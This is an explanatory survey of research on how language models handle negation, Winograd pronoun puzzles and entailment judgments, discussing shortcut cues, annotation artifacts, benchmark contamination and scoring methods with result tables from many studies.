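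Another of their results fits the idea of under-reporting better. When they replaced the keywords with a question and asked for a full sentence in reply, accuracy rose almost to the yes/no level. A question raises the possibility that lions live in the ocean, which gives a writer a reason to deny it. Text must contain many such denials after questions but few elsewhere.

### Too few negatives, or trouble with "not"?

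A rival explanation is that models handle the word "not" badly, however often people write negatives. The two formats help to separate these explanations because neither the lion question nor the keywords contain "not". Most of the models could reject false statements when asked, so a shortage of written negatives hadn't stopped them from learning the facts. Their failures with keywords can't come from misreading "not". The rival explanation has more support for Kassner and Schütze's items, which did require models to read "not".

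Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in training text. But equal numbers of positive and negative sentences were not enough, at least in the small artificial corpus on which they trained a BERT model from scratch. The sentences described 200 subjects using pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". For some subjects, the corpus included only the positive sentences or only the negative ones, and the model had to infer the rest. It got about 90% right on sentences it had seen and about 20% on those it hadn't.

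Further training to label sentences as true or false raised the score on new sentences to 100%. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Reddy and colleagues (2021) also reduced BERT's error rate on the negated LAMA items to 4%, using negated sentences and a training objective that lowers the probability of unwanted words. Both results suggest that penalising a model for ignoring negatives during training matters more than how many negatives it sees.

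A much larger model has since shown a similar weakness. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that told false stories, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, while repeatedly warning that they were false. After this training, Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, answered as if such stories were true 88.6% of the time, up from 2.5%. Yet models recognised the stories as false when the same documents were in the prompt rather than in the training data. However, these documents told the false stories at length, unlike a plain sentence such as "Ed Sheeran did not win".

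Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied the internals of six open models. They used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and checked whether the model preferred a right answer to a wrong one. The models chose correctly 92% to 97% of the time without "not", but only 45% to 58% of the time with it, when guessing would give 50%. Adding "not" moved the models' preferences in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough to make them prefer the right answer.

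Models process text in a series of layers. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention in the later layers, where it promoted words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog". Switching off this attention raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%, but they reported the best setting for each model, so these figures slightly overstate the improvement.

So "not" does affect the models' predictions, but a familiar word pair often has a stronger effect. This is evidence that a shortage of negative statements isn't the whole explanation. Reporting bias may still contribute, because models learn those word pairs from what people choose to write.

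### Negation in 2026

Newer models still make this mistake. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and the same questions with a negation, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would do as an answer to the second. They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly and counted how often it repeated its answer after the negation. The table gives the rates for six of the models, leaving out questions about pictures:

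| Model | Simple facts (PopQA) | Average of four text tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7% | 45.2% |

Larger Gemma models repeated themselves less. This improves on the older pattern summarised in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), where larger models handled negation no better than smaller ones, or worse, unless they were trained to follow instructions. The same work found that accuracy differed greatly between negation as a prefix and negation as the word "not", even when the meaning was identical.

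The repetition rates probably overstate how badly models understand "not". Nobody normally asks what isn't the capital of Spain, because the question has thousands of equally good answers. A helpful reader might take the "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid". Telling the models that the "not" was deliberate would show how much of the repetition comes from treating it as a slip. Yoon and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

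Their other findings are harder to explain charitably. The open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. They also tended to have a favourite replacement, such as "Paris" for capitals, and erred especially often when that favourite was the answer they had to avoid. In the models they examined internally, negation weakened the original answer and strengthened the favourite, but the models did not use the original answer to determine what to exclude.

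Models can do better on negated questions when worked examples show them how to answer the ordinary question first and then rule that answer out. Rezaei and Reformat (2023), in *Negated Complementary Commonsense using Large Language Models*, found that a version of GPT-3 gave acceptable answers to 88.7% of ordinary questions and 78.7% of negated ones. With such examples, its score on negated questions rose to 89.8%. They chose the types of question on which the model did worst, so the original gap was probably larger than usual.

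Training can also help, but it can teach a new shortcut. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions in several ways. Ordinary training on example answers raised the share of changed answers on simple facts from 58.1% to 96.8%, but the most common answer in each category rose from 9% to about 92% of the model's replies. When the answer to avoid was also the model's most common replacement, this training lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%. A method that required a bigger correction when the model was more confident did almost as well overall, at 96.6%, and kept the answers varied.

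## Pronoun puzzles: the Winograd Schema Challenge

In the negation tests, adding "not" turned a helpful word pair into a misleading one. The Winograd Schema Challenge also depends on changing a word, but its designers tried to write puzzles in which familiar word pairs would give no help at all. The best-known example is this pair:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
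- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. People work this out easily because they know how objects fit into containers. Trophies and suitcases can both be large or small, so counting how often "trophy" appears near "large" shouldn't help.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, and named it after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar pair in 1972. The usual version has 273 sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why it uses pairs. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. A program can do better only by using a clue that involves the word that differs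 between the two sentences.

### Racing cars and school buses

Some clues involve the changed word. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" breaks the challenge's rules because people often write that racecars are fast and seldom mention that they drive slowly in the pit lane. A model can therefore pick the racecar without using the words "zoomed by". If the last word is "slow", a similar association leads the model to pick the bus, so it gets both sentences right. The actual challenge uses a delivery truck instead of a racecar.

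A few such items got in anyway. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, showed three people only the clause containing the pronoun and the two possible nouns, such as "get it repaired" with "the tree" and "the roof". In 37 of the 273 items (13.5%), all three agreed that one noun was much more strongly associated with the clause.

Trichelair and colleagues then tested language models by putting each noun in place of the pronoun and taking the more probable version as the model's answer. The results below compare the probability of only the words after the noun for GPT-2, and the models in the first two rows were groups of smaller models working together:

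| Model | All 273 items | 37 associative items | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 10 models | 61.5% | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| Group of 14 models | 63.7% | 83.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 61.5% | 78.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 69.2% | 91.9% | 65.7% |

The larger GPT-2 did 26 points better on the associative items than on the rest, which is good evidence that it used the cue. But these items are so few that leaving them out lowers its score by only 3.5 points, and they can't explain how later models reached 90%.

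A second check swapped the two nouns. If Emma and Janie change places in a sentence about passing a ball, the right answer changes too. The swap was possible for 131 items. On these, the larger GPT-2's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8% after the swap, and the accuracy of the group of 14 models fell from 63.4% to 53.4%.

The larger GPT-2 correctly changed its answer in 63% of cases. When Trichelair and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, including the noun itself, the larger model did so in only 45% of cases and the smaller GPT-2 in 27%. Guessing would give 50%. The models probably kept choosing whichever name was more common in their training text, although that is irrelevant to who passed the ball.

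### Scoring by pair

By late 2019, a version of RoBERTa had reached 90% accuracy, close to the 92% to 96% that people score. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that much of this progress didn't reflect better common sense. They proposed giving a point only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right.

Normal scoring gives partial credit for a constant preference. A model that picks "trophy" for both sentences gets one of them right, although it hasn't responded to the change from "large" to "small". The two scores have a simple relationship:

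normal score = pairs with both right + ½ × pairs with one right

pair score = pairs with both right

The right answer flips between the two sentences in a pair, so a model that gets exactly one right has chosen the same noun both times. The difference between the normal score and the pair score is half the share of pairs in which this happens. Random guessing scores 50% under normal scoring and 25% by pair.

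Elazar and colleagues retrained the RoBERTa model on about 40,000 similar puzzles that Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues had collected from crowd workers for *WinoGrande* (2019). The retrained model's normal score on the Winograd challenge was 89.7%, and its pair score was 79.4%. That works out to 28 mistakes on 272 sentences, each in a different pair.

The ten-point drop isn't by itself evidence of a cue, since any model that makes mistakes will lose points under pair scoring. If the mistakes had been independent, the pair score would have been about 0.897², or 80.5%, which is almost the same as the actual score. Pair scoring also doesn't detect the racing car association, which gives the right answer to both sentences.

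### Puzzles with the important parts missing

To look for cues of that kind, Elazar and colleagues removed parts of the sentences. In one control they deleted both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. They expected a model without shortcuts to do no better than guessing. The table gives the pair scores, for which guessing gives 25%:

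| What the model saw | Winograd | Winograd without associative items | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 79.4% | 79.1% | 58.5% |
| Nouns deleted | 40.4% | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 33.9% | 25.0% | 22.3% |

The model beat chance on both Winograd controls, so some of the puzzles contain clues that make the full sentence unnecessary. But the first control still keeps some of the meaning. Someone given "trophy" and "suitcase" could guess that the trophy was supposed to go inside the suitcase, and then work out which was too large. On the second, stricter control, the model no longer beat chance once the 37 associative items were removed.

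Elazar and colleagues also trained RoBERTa using the part of the model that normally fills in blanks. Its pair score on full Winograd sentences rose slightly to 80.9%, while its scores on the two controls fell to 29.8% and 22.3%. This suggests that the cues these controls detect contributed little to the high score.

### Without practice puzzles

Training on practice puzzles can also teach a model facts. One Winograd puzzle requires knowing that steel is strong, and one of the WinoGrande training sentences begins "I bought a steel property at the same time as my wooden property". Elazar and colleagues therefore tested models that had not been trained on practice puzzles. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the word that differs between the two sentences of a Winograd pair, as in "because the trophy is too ___". The model had to choose between "large" and "small".

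| Model | Winograd, normal | Winograd, by pair | WinoGrande, normal | WinoGrande, by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| BERT-large | 61.4% | 23.9% | 55.6% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.9% | 47.8% | 54.9% | 12.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 20.8% |

RoBERTa's headline score of about 90% had fallen to 47.8%, or 42.5% without the associative items. On the Winograd puzzles, RoBERTa and ALBERT did much better than chance even without those items. Elazar and colleagues concluded that all the models they tested performed randomly, but that is true only of WinoGrande, which they trusted more because their controls had found fewer cues in it.

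RoBERTa's pair score of 12.5% on WinoGrande is half of what guessing would give, so "randomly" isn't quite right here either. Together with the normal score of 54.9%, it means that RoBERTa chose the same word for both sentences in about 85% of pairs. It strongly preferred one of the two words, whichever noun came before it, and normal scoring hid this preference by giving half credit for each of these pairs.

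Elazar and colleagues also measured how ALBERT's pair score on WinoGrande rose with practice. It was 17% with no practice, 53% with 2,000 puzzles and 64% with 16,000. They saw the slow later gains as a sign that practice is a poor way to teach common sense. But they acknowledged that ALBERT may have already known the facts it needed and only had to practice using them, since 2,000 puzzles can't contain many of the facts that the other puzzles require.

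### How WinoGrande filters out easy puzzles

Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted a test that was both larger and harder to solve with shortcuts. They asked crowd workers to write pairs on random topics, and had other workers discard puzzles that were ambiguous or that word association alone could solve. About 53,000 sentences remained. They then used a program called AFLite to find patterns that people might miss:

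1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the puzzles, then discard those puzzles.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining puzzle into a list of numbers.
3. Train 64 very simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a random 10,000 puzzles, and have them predict the answers to the rest.
4. Remove up to 500 puzzles that the classifiers most often get right, as long as they get each one right at least 75% of the time.
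5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until fewer than 500 puzzles qualify for removal.

This left 12,282 puzzles. In one of the removed pairs, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because "he" was very weak (in one sentence) or very strong (in the other). The positive word goes with the person in the more positive situation. Many writers had used this pattern, so a classifier could learn the annotation artifact from other puzzles.

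After filtering, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test puzzles and people scored 94.0%. Versions of BERT and RoBERTa that saw only the words around the blank scored 50% to 52%, so associations with those words no longer helped much.

AFLite removes puzzles that are easy for simple classifiers, regardless of why they are easy. The climbing puzzle fits a pattern, but a person would also solve it by knowing that harder walls take more strength. AFLite cannot make Eisenstein's distinction between harmful and harmless correlations. It also relied on RoBERTa's representation of the puzzles, so the remaining ones may be especially hard for RoBERTa and similar models.

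A footnote in Sakaguchi and colleagues' paper suggests that the discarded puzzles offered more than shortcuts. RoBERTa did no better than chance when they trained it only on the 9,248 filtered training puzzles. It scored 74.7% when they trained it on a similar number from the full training set, which included the discarded puzzles. The discarded puzzles taught it either something useful or cues that the filter had missed.

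Some cues survived the filtering. Kocijan and colleagues found a puzzle in the filtered set in which a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who had "terrible nerves". "Anxiety" and "nerves" often appear together, so a model could answer from that association. The classifiers may miss a cue like this because they detect patterns shared by many puzzles, and this one depends on a single pair of words. In another puzzle, the question is what was square, and the text already states that the tablecloths were square.

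The filter also often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the sentences had no partner, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Sentences without partners can't be scored by pair, and they seem to be easier, since Elazar and colleagues' RoBERTa model scored 78.3% on the whole development set and 71.5% on the sentences that still had partners.

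Faulty puzzles make high scores harder to interpret. For *WinoWhat* (2025), Gevers, De Marez and colleagues rejected 82 of the 1,267 puzzles in the development set because of bad grammar, word associations and other flaws. More generally, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues found in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) that wrong answer keys in popular tests can hide models' remaining failures.

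### Puzzles that models have already seen

A model can learn general associations between words from ordinary text, as in the racing car example, or from practice puzzles, as in the weak climber example. It can also answer the trophy puzzle without any such association, by memorizing one sentence from a web page about the Winograd challenge. This is called contamination.

RoBERTa solved the trophy pair in both of Elazar and colleagues' controls, although "trophy" has no obvious link with "large". They found the sentence on several websites, two of which were in the web collection that RoBERTa's developers had drawn on. Memorisation is therefore plausible, but they couldn't confirm that RoBERTa had trained on those pages.

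Contamination is much more common for the original challenge than for WinoGrande. According to figures cited by Gevers and colleagues, 58.2% of the Winograd puzzles appear in RedPajama, a large open training collection. They searched an earlier version of RedPajama for WinoGrande's development puzzles and found only 1.7% of them. Llama 1 models, whose training text resembled that earlier version, weren't significantly better on the puzzles found there than on the others.

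Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested the effect by planting WinoGrande puzzles, some once and others up to 256 times, in the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models then did worse on the partners of the planted sentences than on puzzles they had never seen, as you would expect if a model remembers "trophy" as the answer and repeats it when "large" becomes "small". Pair scoring would catch this mistake, but it wouldn't help if the model had memorised both sentences, which is a risk because websites usually print the Winograd puzzles in pairs.

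Gevers and colleagues instead reworded each sentence to put the blank at the end, and every model they tested did worse on the reworded development set. The largest Llama 2 model's accuracy fell from 78% to 70% on that set, and from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100 original Winograd puzzles. The bigger drop fits the idea that models had memorised many of the originals.

However, the scoring changed along with the wording. For the original puzzles, Gevers and colleagues compared the probabilities of the words after the noun. For the reworded ones, they compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves, which favours the more common noun. Trichelair and colleagues' results suggest that this can matter a lot, so the drop doesn't measure memorisation alone.

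### What a high score shows

At the challenge's only official contest, in 2016, the best program answered 58% of a preliminary set of pronoun questions correctly. Researchers have since declared the challenge defeated, including Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped to create it. Kocijan and colleagues accept that language models are now very good at working out what pronouns refer to. They think the mistake was to assume that, because people seem to use common sense to do this, a program would have to use it too.

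Kocijan and colleagues also point out that the criticism of practice puzzles in *Back to Square One* doesn't apply to models that were never given any. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the Winograd puzzles without practice, though its training text included some of them. They think large models could probably also solve new puzzles on topics the challenge doesn't cover.

They don't treat this as proof of common sense because the test is narrow. A model might use the fact that large things don't fit in small containers when it interprets a pronoun, but fail to use it when planning how to load a van. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for that choice.

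*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes a hybrid system that combined language models with a conventional program for resolving references. Combining the two usually improved accuracy even for pronouns, both in sentences from real text and in puzzles like Winograd's.

### Weak bodybuilders

A more direct test of whether a model depends on associations is to make those associations point to the wrong answer. *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2024) takes puzzles such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and changes the man to a bodybuilder and the son to a frail senior. "Weak" still refers to the person who couldn't do the lifting, but it now goes better with the senior, so the sentence is cue-inconsistent. The other sentence of the pair is cue-inconsistent too, because "heavy"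 refers to the senior but goes better with the bodybuilder.

GPT-4 Turbo's pair score was 80.9% on the original puzzles and 37.3% on about 100 reversed sentences written by people. It got both sentences wrong in about 29% of the reversed pairs, compared with 9% of the original pairs. Following the association could explain the higher rate, but so could guessing, which gets both sentences wrong 25% of the time.

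With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's pair score on the reversed puzzles rose to 68.6%, compared with 86.0% on the originals. So it could solve many of the puzzles it had failed, but the associations still seemed to cause trouble. Part of the remaining gap may exist because Han and colleagues chose replacements that made an older model, Flan-T5, give the wrong answer. People might also hesitate over puzzles that reverse a familiar association, such as one with a weak bodybuilder.

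Telling a model to replace the two people with "PersonX" and "PersonY" before answering should remove the misleading association. This instruction raised the pair score of Llama 3.1 70B from 11.8% to 68.6%. But prompts with written explanations of similar puzzles raised it just as much, so the improvement may have come from clearer instructions.

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024. No one seems to have published results for the leading models of 2026 on the reversed puzzles or on Elazar and colleagues' controls. Models have improved so much at other kinds of reasoning that 37.3% is probably far below what they would score. Their scores on the original puzzles can't confirm this, because the answers have been online for years. A better test would be to give both models and people new reversed pairs written after the models' training data ended.

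## Judging whether one sentence follows from another

Entailment tests check inference directly, unlike Winograd puzzles, which test it through the choice of a noun. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the system must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it (makes it false) or is neutral (leaves it open). For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube". The reverse doesn't follow, because a company can own something it didn't buy.

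In 2018, two research groups found that entailment, though a relation between two sentences, could often be judged by reading only one of them.

### Guessing from the hypothesis alone

To create a popular test called SNLI, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three sentences for each, one per label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar test with more varied premises, the classifier scored 52% to 54%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

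The classifier was using annotation artifacts. A quick way to contradict a caption about people doing something is to write that they are asleep, so "sleeping" became a sign of contradiction. "Cat" did too, probably because many photos showed dogs. Some workers also seem to have imitated the instructions, in which two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors", so "animals" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

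The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the classifier had guessed correctly and 72.7% on the rest. But Gururangan and colleagues warned against simply deleting the easy items, because some of them test real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) also tested a hypothesis-only program on ten datasets. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common label. Not all of this success came from artifacts, because one dataset had hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge from general knowledge. The program scored 86.6% on that dataset, higher than the best published result of 80.6%.

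These programs had trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same test. A large language model without that training may still have learned other cues from ordinary text.

### Conclusions that the model already accepts

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for such cues in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. Their main test, Levy/Holt, had 1,784 items, half of them entailments. In each item, the premise and hypothesis name the same two things and differ only in the relation they state between them, as in the Google example. Each entailment also appears with its premise and hypothesis swapped, and the swapped version is not an entailment. The prompts included four solved examples with explanations.

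McKenna and colleagues called the first cue attestation bias. A model with this bias answers "entailed" because the hypothesis appeared in its training text, regardless of the premise. To find out which hypotheses were "attested", they asked each model whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown.

A model might accept more attested hypotheses simply because more of them really follow from their premises. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the premises with random ones about the same people or things:

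- **Original:** George Bush was the Governor of Texas, so George Bush is a politician from Texas.
- **New premise:** George Bush resided in Texas, so George Bush is a politician from Texas.

The conclusion is just as true and familiar in the second version, but it no longer follows, since most people who live in Texas aren't politicians. After the swap, "entailed" should nearly always be the wrong answer.

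GPT-3.5 still gave that answer for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, so the mistake was 2.2 times as likely when the hypothesis was attested. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. The researchers checked the random premises and found that 9.6% entailed the hypothesis by chance. Those cases could explain the 22-point gap only if they were heavily concentrated among the attested hypotheses.

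One of the four solved examples given to the models also showed that a true hypothesis need not follow from its premise. "If Google owns Youtube, then Google bought Youtube" was labelled neutral even though Google did buy YouTube. Explicitly telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true made little difference. With that instruction, it gave the wrong answer for 39.0% of attested hypotheses and 17.6% of the others.

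The results are strong evidence that the models' answers depended on more than the premise, but weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model that answers "true" may have inferred the claim from related facts without having read it. To check for quirks of individual models, McKenna and colleagues also sorted the hypotheses by a majority vote of all three models. They found similar effects, though three models can agree on a claim that none of them has read word for word.

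### Changing the names

In another experiment, McKenna and colleagues kept the inference the same but replaced the names in it with placeholders, with names that are rare in news text, or with common ones. India exporting tons of rice entails that India exports rice, and the same holds for any other place and food. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 answered "entailed". The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall, using the fact that half of the items were entailments.

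| Version | Example premise | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | India exports tons of rice | 92.3% | 56% |
| Placeholders | location X exports tons of food Y | 75.7% | 41% |
| Rare names | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | 66.5% | 35% |
| Common names | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | 55.3% | 25% |

McKenna and colleagues emphasised the falling figures in the third column and concluded that models use names to look up what they have memorised. But GPT-3.5 also made fewer false claims of entailment, so its accuracy fell only from about 68% to 65%. LLaMA's accuracy fell by about 4 points and PaLM's by 8 or 9. The original names seem to have made GPT-3.5 more willing to answer "entailed" in general, as attestation bias would.

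All three models recognised fewer entailments with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues concluded that the more training text a model has seen about something, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about it. A simpler explanation is that the training text gives the model evidence against the claim that Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples, but no evidence either way about Sloterdijk's oatmeal cookies. Under both explanations, the model's answer depends on facts that are irrelevant to whether one sentence follows from the other.

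### Rare words and common words

The other cue McKenna and colleagues tested is relative frequency. A model with this bias outputs "entailed" when the wording of the premise is rarer than that of the hypothesis.

Judging that one sentence follows from another because its words are more common often gives the right answer. Every sprint is a run, but many runs aren't sprints, so "run" applies to more events and usually appears more often in text. An inference from "sprint" to "run" therefore goes from a specific, rare word to a general, common one, as does the inference from "consists chiefly of alcohol" to "contains alcohol". *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) reports that in WordNet, a database that records which words are more general than others, the general verbs are on average about three times as frequent as the specific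 ones.

But the rule uses only counts, not what the words mean. "Sprint" is also rarer than "eat", but someone who sprints isn't necessarily eating. The rule can also miss a valid inference. Every dog is a mammal, but people write "dog" far more often than "mammal", because the more specific word is usually more useful to the reader. "Mammal" covers more animals but has a much lower reporting rate.

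McKenna and colleagues estimated frequencies from Google's counts for books published between 1950 and 2019, as a substitute for the models' training text. They excluded the third of the items with the smallest differences in frequency. On the remaining Levy/Holt items, the rule gives the right answer for 972 of 1,192, or 82%. On RTE-1, an older test with longer and more varied sentences, it is right for only 54%.

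To test whether the models followed this rule, the researchers again used random premises, this time replacing names with placeholders so that the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. The models wrongly answered "entailed" more often when the premise was rarer than the hypothesis, 1.6 times as often for LLaMA, 1.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for PaLM.

### Scores with and without the cues

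McKenna and colleagues then scored the models separately on the cue-consistent and cue-inconsistent items of the original Levy/Holt test, for each of the two cues. The scores below measure how well a model separates entailments from other items, with 0 for chance and 100 for a perfect result:

| Model | Attestation, cue-consistent | Attestation, cue-inconsistent | Frequency, cue-consistent | Frequency, cue-inconsistent |
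|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did little better than chance when attestation pointed to the wrong answer. Frequency made a much smaller difference, about 10 points for each model, but the gap rose to between 13 and 20 points when placeholders replaced the names.

Attestation probably doesn't explain the whole gap in the first two columns. When placeholders replaced the names, GPT-3.5 scored 67.1 on the cue-consistent items and 18.8 on the cue-inconsistent ones, a 48-point difference. It judged almost none of the hypotheses true without the names, so it can't have been relying on remembered facts about them. The cue-inconsistent items may have been harder.

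These gaps also did little to inflate the models' overall scores. Between 53% and 56% of the items were consistent with attestation, depending on the model. Multiplying the excess over one half by the gap gives an inflation of only 2 or 3 points. Frequency adds about 3 points, because its gap is small even though most items are consistent with it. (This is a rough calculation, since scores of this kind aren't simple averages over items.)

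Attestation helps so little overall because the test includes reversed items. "Google owns YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube" are both true, so a model that answers from memory accepts the inference in both directions and gets one of them right. It would get no credit under pair scoring, as used in the Winograd tests. On a test without reversed items, the same habit could score much higher.

The effect of attestation also varied between tests. On RTE-1, GPT-3.5 scored 37 points lower on items inconsistent with attestation, but PaLM scored only 4 points lower.

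Outside a test, answering from memory is sometimes useful, because people often just want to know whether something is true. It is a problem when they ask what a particular document says. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions from a company's rulebook. If its training data included similar rules from elsewhere, it might report one of those as the company's own.

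### Newer models

McKenna and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-4, using the other three models' majority vote to decide which hypotheses were attested. They measured its performance with F1, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 85.1 when attestation pointed to the right answer and 67.6 when it didn't. Always answering "entailed" would have scored 70.3 and 62.0 respectively, so GPT-4's advantage over that strategy shrank from about 15 points to about 6.

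In 2025, Cheng and colleagues repeated the frequency comparison on four later models. They then trained the models on additional entailment examples and tested them again. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Cue-consistent | Cue-inconsistent | Cue-consistent, after training | Cue-inconsistent, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
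| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

The larger Llama model scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter model on both kinds of item, but the gap between the two kinds was no smaller. Training raised the three small models' scores by 7 to 18 points on cue-consistent items and hardly changed their scores on the other items. With only an overall score, this would have looked like an improvement in reasoning.

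The models probably learned the frequency rule from their training examples. When the premise entailed the hypothesis, the verbs in the hypothesis were nearly six times as frequent as those in the premise. In the other examples, they were less than a third as frequent. The gap widened less when Cheng and colleagues trained two of the small models on other datasets, in which the frequencies differed much less.

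The gap that existed before training is harder to interpret. Frequency and generality are correlated, so the cue-consistent entailments are mostly inferences from specific to general, which may be easier for people as well as models. A comparison with people's scores on the same items would help settle this.

In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) designed these training examples to correct the other bias. The examples are valid inferences with false conclusions, so a model can't get them right by remembering the conclusion. According to the later paper on frequency, this training substantially improved inference and reduced hallucinations, but it also made the models more dependent on word frequency.

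In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to exploit attestation bias instead of removing it. Their method has a model rewrite the premise as several statements it already classifies as true, then combines the model's answers about what follows from each. For instance, to judge whether buying something entails owning it, the model could generate several well-known purchases. If it answers in every case that the buyer owns the item, the inference is probably sound.

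The evidence on the newest models comes from related tests, not from repeats of the premise swap. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models new information about a conclusion and asks both how it affects the conclusion and whether the conclusion still follows. When the information weakened the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the effect 95.4% of the time, but correctly judged whether the conclusion still followed only 20.3% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. These models, too, kept accepting conclusions that the evidence no longer supported, though not necessarily because those conclusions had appeared in their training data.

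A general preference for "yes" could produce some of these errors. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that current models, including those that reason before answering, can have extreme preferences for "yes" or "no", depending on the model. Such a preference makes a raw count of wrong "entailed" answers poor evidence of attestation bias, but it wouldn't by itself explain why McKenna and colleagues' models accepted attested hypotheses twice as often as others.

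### Recovering entailment from what people leave out

The patterns in text that give models misleading cues might also contain enough information to work out entailment properly. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves that this works for certain idealised speakers and tests the idea in a miniature world.

The simplest of these speakers chooses at random among all the sentences they believe. Let *x* be "John has at least two cats" and *y* be "John has a cat". Whenever the speaker believes *x*, they also believe *y*, so after saying *x* they are as likely to say *y* as to repeat *x*:

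*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*)

If *x* didn't entail *y*, then in some situations the speaker could repeat *x* but would never say *y*, so *p*(*xy*) would be lower than *p*(*xx*). The two probabilities are therefore equal exactly when *x* entails *y*, and anyone who knew them could detect entailment without knowing what the sentences mean.

Real speakers don't repeat themselves at random. The paper's more realistic speaker prefers sentences that give the listener new information and avoids long or complicated ones, as the maxim of quantity suggests. For this speaker, *x* entails *y* exactly when

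*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$)

where $ means that the text ends. The left side compares saying *y* after *x* with stopping after *x*. If *x* entails *y*, neither adds any information, so the ratio depends only on how much effort *y* takes. The right side measures that effort by comparing the probability of saying *y* twice with that of saying it once and stopping.

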